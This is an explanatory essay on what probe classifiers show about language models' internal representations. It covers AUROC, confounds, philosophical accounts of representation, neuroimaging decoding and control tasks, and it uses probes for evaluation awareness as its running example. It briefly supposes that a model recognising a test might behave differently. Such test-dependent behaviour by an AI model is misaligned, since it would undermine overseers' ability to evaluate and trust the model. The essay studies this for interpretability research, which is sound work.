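# Does high probe accuracy show that a model represents a concept?

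## What is a probe, and what does its score measure?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network. The network stays frozen while the probe learns to predict a label, such as whether a statement is true or whether a prompt comes from a test. Probes take little compute to train, and they often score close to 100% on examples they have not seen. Researchers have often taken such scores as evidence that the network represents the labelled concept. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, for example, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that probes could separate test prompts from real user prompts using the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. They took this to suggest that current models "internally represent this distinction". Whether a score can support that conclusion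 depends on what it measures, which in turn depends on how researchers build the probe.

### From text to activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model of the same family). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in that model. Each layer computes an update for each token position and adds it to the vector already there. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, layer $\ell$ does this in two steps:

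$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from other positions in the text. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that works on each position separately. Leaving aside some rescaling, the vector at layer $\ell$ is the original token vector plus all the attention and MLP updates so far.

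An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. The activation at the last token of a prompt can hold information about the whole prompt, because attention can bring information from earlier tokens to that position. This can include the topic, language, layout, tone and likely next word all at once, with nothing in the vector to show which numbers encode which kind of information.

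### How researchers build a probe

To test whether a model distinguishes test questions from ordinary user requests, a researcher first needs a labelled dataset. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) uses test questions from three public benchmarks, which cover academic subjects, school science and arithmetic word problems, and user requests from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Each prompt is labelled "test" or "user request" according to its source, without anyone judging it individually.

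The researcher then runs every prompt through the frozen model and records one activation for each, at a chosen layer and token position. Devbunova recorded activations at the last token, at ten layers in the middle and later parts of the network. Other researchers average over all the tokens. According to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), people usually pick the layer either by the rule of thumb that the middle layers are richest in information or by training a probe at every layer, and often at every position. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) chose in a more principled way, by swapping activations between a true statement and a false one to see which swaps changed the model's answer. They settled on the punctuation mark at the end of the statement.

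The best score from a sweep over many probes can be too high if researchers use the same prompts to choose the probe and to report its score. Nguyen and colleagues trained 480 probes, one for each combination of six training sets and 80 layers, and picked the best layer for each training set by its score on one set of prompts. The best of these scores, an AUROC of 0.829, comes from those same prompts, so it is probably a little higher than the probe would get on new ones.

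Next comes the fitting. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and compares it with a threshold. The most common way to find the weights is logistic regression, which models the probability that a prompt is a test question as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ holds one weight per entry, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. With $y = 1$ for a test question and $y = 0$ for a user request, training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the average of $-y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$ as small as possible. That quantity is small when $p$ is close to the label.

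A difference-of-means direction needs no such training. The researcher averages the activations in each condition and subtracts:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{test}} - \mu_{\text{user}}.$$

The score of a new prompt is then $\theta \cdot h$. Marks and Tegmark prefer the difference of means to logistic regression for finding the direction along which a model encodes a concept. If another feature's direction lies at an oblique angle to the concept's, logistic regression tilts its weights away from the concept's direction to cancel the interference. The tilted weights still classify the data well. The difference of means does not tilt, as long as the other feature varies independently of the label.

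The last step is to score the probe on held-out examples, which were not used to fit it. A score on the training examples would mean little, because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labeling of two thousand examples.

### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly at a fixed threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no fixed threshold. The curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Medicine has long used the same measure for diagnostic tests. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* explains that it describes how well a test ranks the sick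 above the healthy.

For example, a probe might score three test questions at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three user requests at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each test question with each user request gives nine pairs. The table shows a 1 for each pair in which the test question scores higher. A tie would count as one half.

| Test question | against 0.6 | against 0.3 | against 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
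| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The test question scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Accuracy on the same six prompts depends on the threshold. At 0.5 the probe gets four of six right (67%), and at 0.65 it gets five (83%). Halving every score leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but no score then reaches 0.5, so accuracy at that threshold drops to 50%. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a study of probes for harmful requests, found this problem in practice, when a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another.

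Accuracy also depends on the share of examples in each class. If 90% of the prompts are user requests, a probe that labels every prompt a user request is 90% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5.

Both measures compare the probe's outputs with the labels, not how the probe produced them. They also depend on more than the model. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) writes the score as a function of the probe, the model and the datasets used for each, so changing any of these can change the score.

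### Where probing came from and what it is for

Belinkov traces probing to two studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The word "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which likened probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They fitted a linear classifier to each layer of a trained network and compared the errors. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the error on held-out images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they probed.

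Language researchers soon applied the method to grammar. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, built ten tasks for sentence vectors, including predicting the number of words, the tense of the main verb and the depth of the grammatical tree. A year later, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Hewitt and Manning found a linear transformation of a language model's activations that recovers the distances between words in such a tree. Unlike ResNet-50, which was trained on labelled photographs to output the same categories that its probes predicted, a language model is trained to predict words, without labels for tree depth. A good score on grammar therefore looked like a discovery about what the model had learned by itself, which is probably part of the appeal of reading probe scores as findings about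 representation.

By 2026, Google had also deployed probes in user-facing versions of its Gemini model to help catch misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself. The best probes performed about as well as a separate Gemini model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. What information a probe uses may not matter much for catching misuse, provided the probe keeps working, but it does matter in research on lying or awareness of being tested, where the score has to serve as evidence about the model.

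### Three claims behind one score

Belinkov notes that researchers have interpreted good probe scores in several ways, often without defining their terms. At least three claims about the probe on test questions need to be kept separate.

The most modest claim is that the label is decodable, meaning that some probe can predict it from activations on data outside its training set. A high held-out score supports this almost by definition. It shows that a weighted sum of the activation's entries separates new benchmark questions from new user requests when both come from the same sources as before. The Stanford researcher John Hewitt makes a similar point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*. People want to know whether a model has developed a notion of some property and encodes it because it helps with the model's task. A probe can only test the narrower hypothesis that the activations have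 features that predict the property on held-out examples better than some baseline, using one family of classifiers trained in one way on one dataset. Hewitt adds that a network can be trained to classify a camera's photographs, but nobody concludes from this that the camera has learned to classify images.

A stronger claim is that the activations carry the concept itself, not just something correlated with it. What this would require is partly a philosophical question, but the example shows a practical obstacle. Benchmark questions tend to come in a fixed layout, often with four lettered options, while people who write to a chatbot rarely use one. The layout is a confound, a property that varies together with the label in the data, so a probe can score well by detecting it instead of the concept. It is also a surface feature, which one can identify without understanding the text. Other surface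 features include length and the presence of certain words. Conneau and colleagues set aside two of their ten tasks, sentence length and word content, as surface tasks for this reason.

Confounds and surface features overlap, but some features are only one or the other. In Devbunova's raw data, the typical benchmark question had 248 characters and the typical user request 113, so length was a confound. Devbunova then sampled the user requests to match the lengths of the benchmark questions. Length was still a surface feature, but it could no longer help a probe much. Subject matter can be a confound without being a surface feature, because recognising it takes some understanding of the text. Benchmarks contain a lot of school science and few requests for cover letters, and a probe could exploit that difference.

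A short argument by Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows why the score cannot settle the matter. Let $T$ be 1 for a test question and 0 for a user request, and let $N$ be 1 if the prompt has a multiple-choice layout and 0 if not. Compare two probe scores:

$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + 0.5\,N.$$

$s_2$ is at least 1 for every test question and at most 0.5 for every user request. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, even though only $s_2$ depends on the layout. If every test question in the dataset has the layout and no user request does, even a probe that uses only $N$ has an AUROC of 1.

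Klein also measured the effect in real models. One set of probes learned to tell from restaurant reviews whether the customer liked the service, using training data in which opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. For the Qwen2.5-7B probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, changing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between the scores for good and bad service.

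The third claim is that the model uses the information the probe reads. In the running example, this would mean that the model answers differently because of that information. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The usual way to check is to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that probes recovered a strong signal distinguishing tests from deployment, but that adding the corresponding direction at a single layer barely changed behaviour in three models. The models may still use the signal, since a stronger change spread over several layers might have more effect.

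*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the three claims need not all be true together. The researchers probed $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, for the fraction of the task still to go. A linear probe accounted for 95% of the variance in that fraction. The researchers then changed the instruction, for example from putting the pear on the plate to putting the apple there, but kept the images the same. The probe's output hardly changed, so it probably depended on what the camera showed and not on which task the robot had been given. A second probe, whose training data included swapped instructions, did respond to the change, but it accounted for only 33% of the variance on ordinary data. When the researchers pushed the activations along the first probe's direction, as if the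 robot were further along in the task, its movements did not shift towards those of the later stage.

The third claim can also be true when the second is false. Suppose the probe on test questions detects only the multiple-choice layout. The model may well use that layout, for instance to decide to answer with a single letter. Shifting its activations along the probe's direction could then change its answers, even if the model does not represent being tested.

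## What would it mean for a model to represent a concept?

People in machine learning often call any activation a representation of the input, whatever it contains. In that sense every language model represents every prompt, so there is nothing for a probe to test. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* is concerned with the stronger sense that philosophers of cognitive science use to explain behaviour. If a model represents the subject of a sentence as plural, that should help explain why it continues with "are", and without that representation it should get more verbs wrong.

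Harding proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property, where a pattern is the set of activations at one place in the network across all the inputs of a task. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property for some input. Some accounts of representation require only information, while others also require use, or both use and the possibility of error.

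Tree rings are a good test case for an account of representation. Where the climate has a growing season, most trees add about one ring a year, so a person can estimate a tree's age by counting the rings in its stump, but nothing in the tree counts them. The account should either deny that the rings represent the tree's age or explain why it is harmless to say that they do.

### Carrying information

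On the most permissive account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) explain in their review, *Use and usability*, that the state must depend statistically on the thing, and not spuriously. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. The account is attractive because a state that carried no information about cats would be a poor candidate for representing them, and because researchers can measure information without first settling what a mind is. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) concludes that if representation is a matter of carrying information, language models face no special barrier to representing the world.

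The usual measure is mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a label $Z$ and an activation $h$,

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Harding points out that a probe's expected loss, the quantity that logistic regression minimises, is never smaller than $H(Z \mid h)$. A low loss on new examples therefore puts a floor under the mutual information. High accuracy does so too. Suppose half of all prompts are test questions, so that $H(Z)$ is one bit, and a probe labels 99% of new prompts correctly. The activations must then carry at least 0.92 bits about the label. On this account of representation, a near-perfect score comes close to settling the matter.

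Carrying information about something is not enough to represent it, however. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) uses them as an example of natural information, which requires no cognitive system. The text of a prompt carries at least as much information about whether the prompt is a test as the model's activations do, because the model computes its activations from the text. And mutual information is symmetric, as *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) notes, so if information were enough, a tree's age would represent its rings.

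The account also does not settle what a state represents, which matters more for research with probes. The number of rings in a tree carries information about its age, and their widths carry information about past droughts. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one. The cell carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, so on this account it plausibly represents all of them. Similarly, activations that separate benchmark questions from user requests may carry information about the source of the prompt, its multiple-choice layout and its subject matter.

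Harding argues that success on unseen inputs rules out a coincidental correlation. Such success makes it unlikely that the correlation is an accident of the training examples, but the correlation could still come from a confound such as the multiple-choice layout, which new questions from the same benchmarks share.

### Being used

A tree uses its outer rings to carry water up the trunk and its older wood to help hold itself up, but it does not use the rings as a record of its age. If a harsh year leaves no ring, the count is one short, but the tree does not then grow as if it were a year younger. Yetman makes a similar point about a map of Toronto. Someone who soaks up spilled milk with it is using the map, but not the information on it.

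Yetman offers four conditions that are together enough for a state $R$ of a system $S$ to represent a feature $z$:

- $R$ carries information about $z$.
- $S$ can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to $z$, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
- $R$ plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

The last condition also narrows down what the map represents. The map carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but a person who navigates with it does nothing related to ink, so the map represents streets and not ink.

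To find out whether a model uses the information in its activations, Harding proposes to alter them. The alteration should make the information about the property less available and leave everything else alone. If the model needs the information, its output should get worse. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers read the activation, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. An alteration $a$ counts only if it makes every successful and plausible stand-in $g$ less certain about the property,

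$$H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)),$$

while probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions as before. In practice a researcher can check only a sample of such probes. What makes one plausible is an open problem, though many researchers assume that it should be linear.

The output must also get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the alteration removes the information about singular and plural, both probabilities should move towards 50%. If the model instead switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, the alteration has damaged something else.

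A probe score therefore gives this test a target and a stand-in for the later layers, but it does not predict the result. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as a general problem for probing, which relies on what the activity correlates with upstream and not on its role downstream. For example, the robot probe that Bhardwaj and colleagues trained was accurate but did not have the matching effect on movement.

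It is harder to say what makes a system use a state *because* it carries certain information. Teleosemantic theories, which Harding draws on, appeal to function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because natural selection favoured pumping. These theories hold that a state's content likewise depends on its function. Some versions emphasise the mechanism that produces the state and others the mechanism that consumes it. The philosopher Nicholas Shea describes internal states that stand in exploitable relations to the world and interact in internal processes to serve some task or function. Natural selection and learning stabilise such tasks. Tree rings fail this test because trees did not evolve them to count the years.

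A language model might pass, because training adjusts its layers until they perform a task well. But it is unclear which training should count. Models first learn to predict text, then are tuned further, and can pick up tasks from examples in a prompt. Harding avoids the question by stipulating the task, so whether a model represents something depends on the task chosen. For example, a model might use the multiple-choice layout when it picks an answer letter but ignore it when it translates the question into French.

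Requiring that the model use the information does not always settle what the activations represent either. If two properties went together in the training data, researchers may find no way to alter the information about one without altering the other. Harding allows that in some such cases there may be no fact of the matter about which of the two the activations represent. For example, if every test in a model's training data was multiple-choice, it might be indeterminate whether the activations represent being a test or being multiple-choice.

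### Being able to be wrong

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to build a theory of representation out of information. In his strict sense of information, smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that if representing something always required carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. Looser, statistical notions of information allow exceptions but still do not identify which cases are errors. Baker and colleagues imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. That person's visual system carries as much information about the object's location as anyone else's, so to explain the mistake we have to suppose that the visual system got the location wrong.

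Harding proposes testing for such errors by correcting them. Suppose that BERT, an early language model from Google, wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation until the stand-in probes classify the word as a noun, while leaving other properties alone, should raise the probability that BERT gives to "grammatical". Unlike the test for use, which uses inputs that the model handles well, this test uses inputs that it gets wrong.

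Wu requires that an error be a failure within the system's own organisation, not just a mismatch that an outside observer notices. For example, when a tree skips a ring, a forester who counts the rings gets the age wrong, but the tree has made no mistake.

Researchers disagree about whether the possibility of error needs a separate condition. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) consider one redundant for their purposes, because a model that represents truth can assign the wrong truth value to a claim, and testing whether the model uses the representation already involves swapping the values. Yetman's list also has no separate condition for error.

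A model can misclassify its input, and this changes how one should read a probe score. Researchers usually compare the probe's output with the true label, which may differ from the model's own classification. Suppose a model mistakes a well-disguised benchmark question for a user request. If the activation represents the model's classification, the probe should output "user request", which would be scored as an error. A score of 100% would mean either that the model classified every prompt correctly or that the probe reads something unaffected by the model's mistakes, such as the prompt's layout.

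### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein ask what it would take for a model to have something like beliefs, which they treat as internal representations of truth. They set four standards and treat each as a matter of degree.

| Standard | What it requires | What a high probe score contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right on statements about which the model should have true beliefs | Direct evidence, for statements like those tested |
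| Coherence | The readings are consistent, survive rephrasing and extend to combinations with "and", "or" and "not" | Nothing, unless the test set includes such variants |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works across different subjects | Nothing, unless the probe is tested on subjects absent from its training data |
| Use | The model tends to use the representation as a belief when it determines its output | Nothing without further experiments |

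High probe accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model represents truth, because researchers can train and test probes only on statements already known to be true or false. Among those statements, truth coincides with other properties, such as being both true and easy to verify online, or being accepted by scientists. The probes in one earlier study were accurate until Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on negated sentences.

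Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but coherent readings should give "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to one. But Herrmann and Levinstein argue that too many properties other than truth also pass such checks, including being believed by most Westerners.

They defend uniformity on practical grounds. A model that tracked truth with a different direction for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but only a uniform representation would let researchers read its beliefs on questions whose answers they do not already know.

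Counting tree rings meets the first three standards fairly well. The count is accurate, comes out much the same from either side of the stump, and works on both oaks and pines. It fails only the standard of use, so better decoding cannot replace evidence about use. That evidence is unusually hard to get for belief. If researchers edit the activation for "people" from plural to singular, the model should switch from "are" to "is". A change in belief has no such fixed effect, because behaviour also depends on the model's aims, and true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker. Awareness of being tested raises the same difficulty, since a model that recognised a test might try harder, behave more cautiously or carry on as before.

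### The dispute over brain scans

Neuroscientists have argued about a similar inference for years. In functional MRI, a scanner measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels while a person looks at, say, stripes at one of two angles. Researchers then train a classifier to predict the angle from the voxel patterns and test it on new trials, much as they would a probe. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) describe what they call the decoder's dictum, the principle that if a classifier can decode information from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence about what those patterns represent. They argue that the dictum is false.

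The case for the dictum also depends on the format of the information. The retina already holds all the information that the visual system can act on, but not in a form that the next cells can easily use to recognise a cat, so later areas have to repackage it. A single neuron could compute roughly the same weighted sum as a linear classifier, so whatever the classifier can read should also be available to the brain. Kriegeskorte and Kievit, two neuroscientists whom Ritchie and colleagues quote, therefore call a property "explicitly represented" if a linear combination of the neurons' activities is enough to read it out. This is also the best argument for linear probes, because their success shows that the activations contain the information in a format simple enough for later layers to use.

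Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain does. In one study, classifiers decoded visual motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Most cells in V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion at all. Low accuracy can also mislead. Recordings from single cells in macaques show that certain face areas strongly represent whose face the animal is seeing, but classifiers could not decode this from scans of the same areas. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* reports that decoding can succeed even when the brain and the researcher use different codes. Its simulation recovered the binary form of numbers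 from their decimal features.

Ritchie and colleagues list studies and reviews by leading figures in the field that rely on the dictum, in answer to the objection that no careful scientist does. *Canonical template tracking*, a later neuroimaging paper, still states that above-chance decoding "informs us of the content of brain representations". The results on motion count against another defence of the dictum, which is to trust only the regions with the best scores.

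The defence that links decoding to behaviour is stronger. In a shape-recognition task, researchers could decode a shape's category from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital cortex, but from the latter only on trials that people answered correctly. This suggests that people's answers depended on the information in the lateral occipital cortex. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as evidence but don't think it is enough, because a region can carry information that merely correlates with the information the brain uses. They would prefer a psychological model that predicts behaviour from the structure of the activity. In two studies, for example, people categorised objects faster when their brain activity lay further from the classifier's boundary, as a standard theory of perceptual decisions predicts.

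These objections apply only partly to language models. A typical voxel in a brain scan is more than two millimetres across, too coarse to pick out the columns of cells that code for the angle of a stripe, so classifiers may succeed through quirks in the measurement. A probe, by contrast, receives exactly the numbers that the model's next layer receives, though nothing in its training stops it from relying on a difference that later layers ignore. Researchers can also edit a model's activations and run it again, which is rarely possible with a human brain, so they have less reason to stop at decoding.

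### A modest use of the word

Baker and colleagues distinguish representations as information, as usable and as used, and stress that the stricter notions are not necessarily more correct, because each suits different research. For example, a researcher can compare linear probes across layers to find where the language of a prompt becomes easy to read. If the probes do best in the middle layers, the researcher can reasonably write that those layers represent the language, as long as this means only that a linear probe can read it there. Harding is also flexible, treating the three conditions as building blocks for a theory and letting the amount of evidence required depend on what one wants to explain. Herrmann and Levinstein ask whether it is fruitful to treat a representation as a belief, which depends partly on how much doing so helps people interpret the model.

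The modest use of "represents" has drawbacks. Yetman warns, following the philosopher William Ramsey, that if every causal step between input and output counts as a representation, the term no longer explains anything. Readers may also take the term to mean more than the evidence supports. Baker and colleagues observe that when a neuroscientist shows a correlation and calls it a representation, people often infer that other brain regions use the information. Similarly, saying that a model "represents that it is being tested" suggests that it may behave differently as a result, while saying that this information is "decodable" does not.

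## Can the probe produce a high score by itself?

Part of a probe's score can come from the probe itself, though even the modest claim that a label is decodable treats the score as a fact about the model's activations. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, instead compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. A powerful enough probe may score highly with very little contribution from the model.

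### More dimensions than examples

There are eight ways to label three points on a sheet of paper as positive or negative. Unless the points all lie on one line, a straight line can separate the positives from the negatives in all eight. With four points at the corners of a square, a straight line can do this for 14 of the 16 labellings. The exceptions are the two in which adjacent corners always have different labels.

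In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published a general count. It assumes that the points are in general position, which on paper means that no three lie on a line, and in more dimensions rules out similar coincidences. The number of labellings of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions that a plane can separate is then

$$C(n,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{i}.$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. Each separable labelling of the old points allows at least one label for the new point. Both labels are possible if a separating plane can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift of the plane then puts the point on either side. Forcing the plane through a given point uses up one dimension, so $C(n+1,d) = C(n,d) + C(n,d-1)$, which leads to the formula. Cover and Efron trace the underlying geometry to Steiner,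 who proved the two- and three-dimensional cases in 1826.

If the number of points is at most the number of dimensions plus one, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals $2^n$, the number of possible labellings, so a plane can separate any labelling. With twice that maximum number of points, a plane can separate exactly half of the possible labellings.

Probing studies often use far fewer prompts than this limit. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-14B, an open language model from Alibaba, on 750 questions. Its activations have 5,120 entries, so a linear probe could perfectly fit any labelling of up to 5,121 prompts in general position, even a random one. Perfect accuracy on the training examples would therefore not be evidence that the model represents the concept.

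Real activations may not be in general position. For example, two copies of the same prompt produce the same activation, so no probe can give them different labels. In practice, this seems to limit probes only a little. *RAPTOR* (2026) checked small training sets from six datasets at 28 layers each and found that a plane could separate the classes perfectly in 152 of the 168 cases.

Testing on held-out examples solves this problem. A probe fitted to coin tosses will get about half of new tosses right, however many dimensions it has. Sahoo and colleagues divided their questions into five parts, trained the probe on four (600 questions), tested it on the fifth (150) and repeated this until every part had served as the test. At layer 32 of 40, the probe assigned every held-out question to the correct class out of three. They also shuffled the labels at random 5,000 times and estimated the probability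 of getting such a score by chance at below 1 in 5,000. The number of dimensions therefore cannot explain the result, though something else about the data might.

Small datasets can also distort held-out scores, sometimes downwards. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, reported some held-out accuracies well below 50% for probes on a copy of Llama-2-13B with randomly shuffled weights, although guessing should give about 50%. One explanation, from the discussion of that post, is that the training set had 2,400 statements in 5,120 dimensions, so a probe could fit accidental patterns. Suppose the full dataset contains ten statements about India, of which five are true. If more of the true ones happen to be in the training set, the probe may learn that statements about India are true, and it will then misclassify the false ones, which are the majority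 in the test set.

### Memorising the parts that recur

A held-out test can detect a probe that has memorised whole examples, but it may not detect one that has memorised the labels of individual words. In part-of-speech tagging, the probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. The test sentences are new, but most of their words also occur in the training sentences. A probe could therefore do well by identifying each word from its activation and giving that word's usual label, even if the network has not computed any grammatical information.

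Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how far a probe can get in this way. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, drawn so that common tags stayed common. A word kept its random tag wherever it occurred, in training and test sentences alike. Because the tags are arbitrary, the network cannot have learned them, and the probe can succeed only by identifying words and memorising their tags. The selectivity of a probe is the difference between its two accuracies:

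$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

They ran the test on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that take context into account. They compared linear probes with multi-layer perceptrons that had one hidden layer, usually of 1,000 units. The untrained network in the table passes ELMo's word vectors through a layer with random weights.

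| Probe | Activations | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo layer 2 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |
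| One hidden layer | Untrained network | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |

On ELMo's layer 1, a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer have nearly the same accuracy on parts of speech, 97.2% and 97.3%. But the probe with a hidden layer also reaches 92.8% accuracy on randomly assigned tags, compared with 71.2% for the linear probe, so its part-of-speech score is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Even the linear probe's accuracy on the random tags is far above chance. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units greatly reduced the probe's accuracy on the random tags and barely lowered its accuracy on parts of speech. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

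Selectivity shows what a probe could have memorised, but not whether it did. A probe that can learn random tags may still use grammatical information when it is available.

Selectivity also depends on the activations being probed. The same linear probe scored 75.7% on the control task with the untrained network and 65.2% with ELMo's second layer, because words are easier to identify from some activations than from others. So if one layer has higher selectivity than another, it may encode more grammar, or the other layer may only make words easier to identify. Probes do slightly better at parts of speech on layer 1 than on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because word identity helps the probes more on layer 1, not because layer 1 represents parts of speech better.

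Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task does not resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. They also question penalising a probe for memorising, since knowing a language involves memorising many words.

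### Control tasks on current models

Researchers still use control tasks, which sometimes change the conclusion. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) probed six models for the answers to a question about the colours of objects. The probes had a hidden layer, and a probe counted as correct if the answer was among its ten best guesses. They scored at least 82% on every model, but control probes did as well or better on all six, perhaps because ten guesses cover most of the common colours. Without the control, the study would have reported six false positives. The same control did not overturn other findings. On a task about the categories that things belong to, probes on one Gemma model scored at least 93% and the controls at most 20%. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), which used similar probes on BERT and a small Llama model, also found that control probes scored much lower on all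 five of its tasks.

Selectivity can be hard to interpret. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) followed two small, open Pythia models through their training. Selectivity was negative throughout for a word's distance from the word it depends on and for the word's depth in the grammatical tree. Both properties depend mainly on the rest of the sentence, so their true values were harder to decode than random values attached to each word. The real probes still improved steadily during training, so the negative selectivity does not show that the models had learned nothing about either property. On other tasks, which used word sequences, the training and test sets had no sequences in common. The control probes then did worse than a constant guess, which pushed selectivity above the real probe's score.

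Splitting the data so that no item appears in both the training set and the test set prevents a probe from scoring well by memorizing items. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count the letters in words, argues that control tasks do not apply to its probes because its training and test sets share no words.

Belinkov notes that it is less clear what a control task should be for labels that belong to a whole prompt, such as "test" or "user request". If every prompt occurs once and gets its own random label, nothing the probe memorises will help it with the next prompt, so its control accuracy will be at chance and selectivity will be accuracy minus chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows this in small networks trained on symbolic puzzles, such as whether a string has an even number of ones. The researchers shuffled the labels between whole strings, and the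 control probes on that puzzle averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while probes trained on the real labels scored almost 100%. The control result rules out a mistake in the procedure, such as test examples leaking into the training set, but otherwise adds little to an ordinary held-out score.

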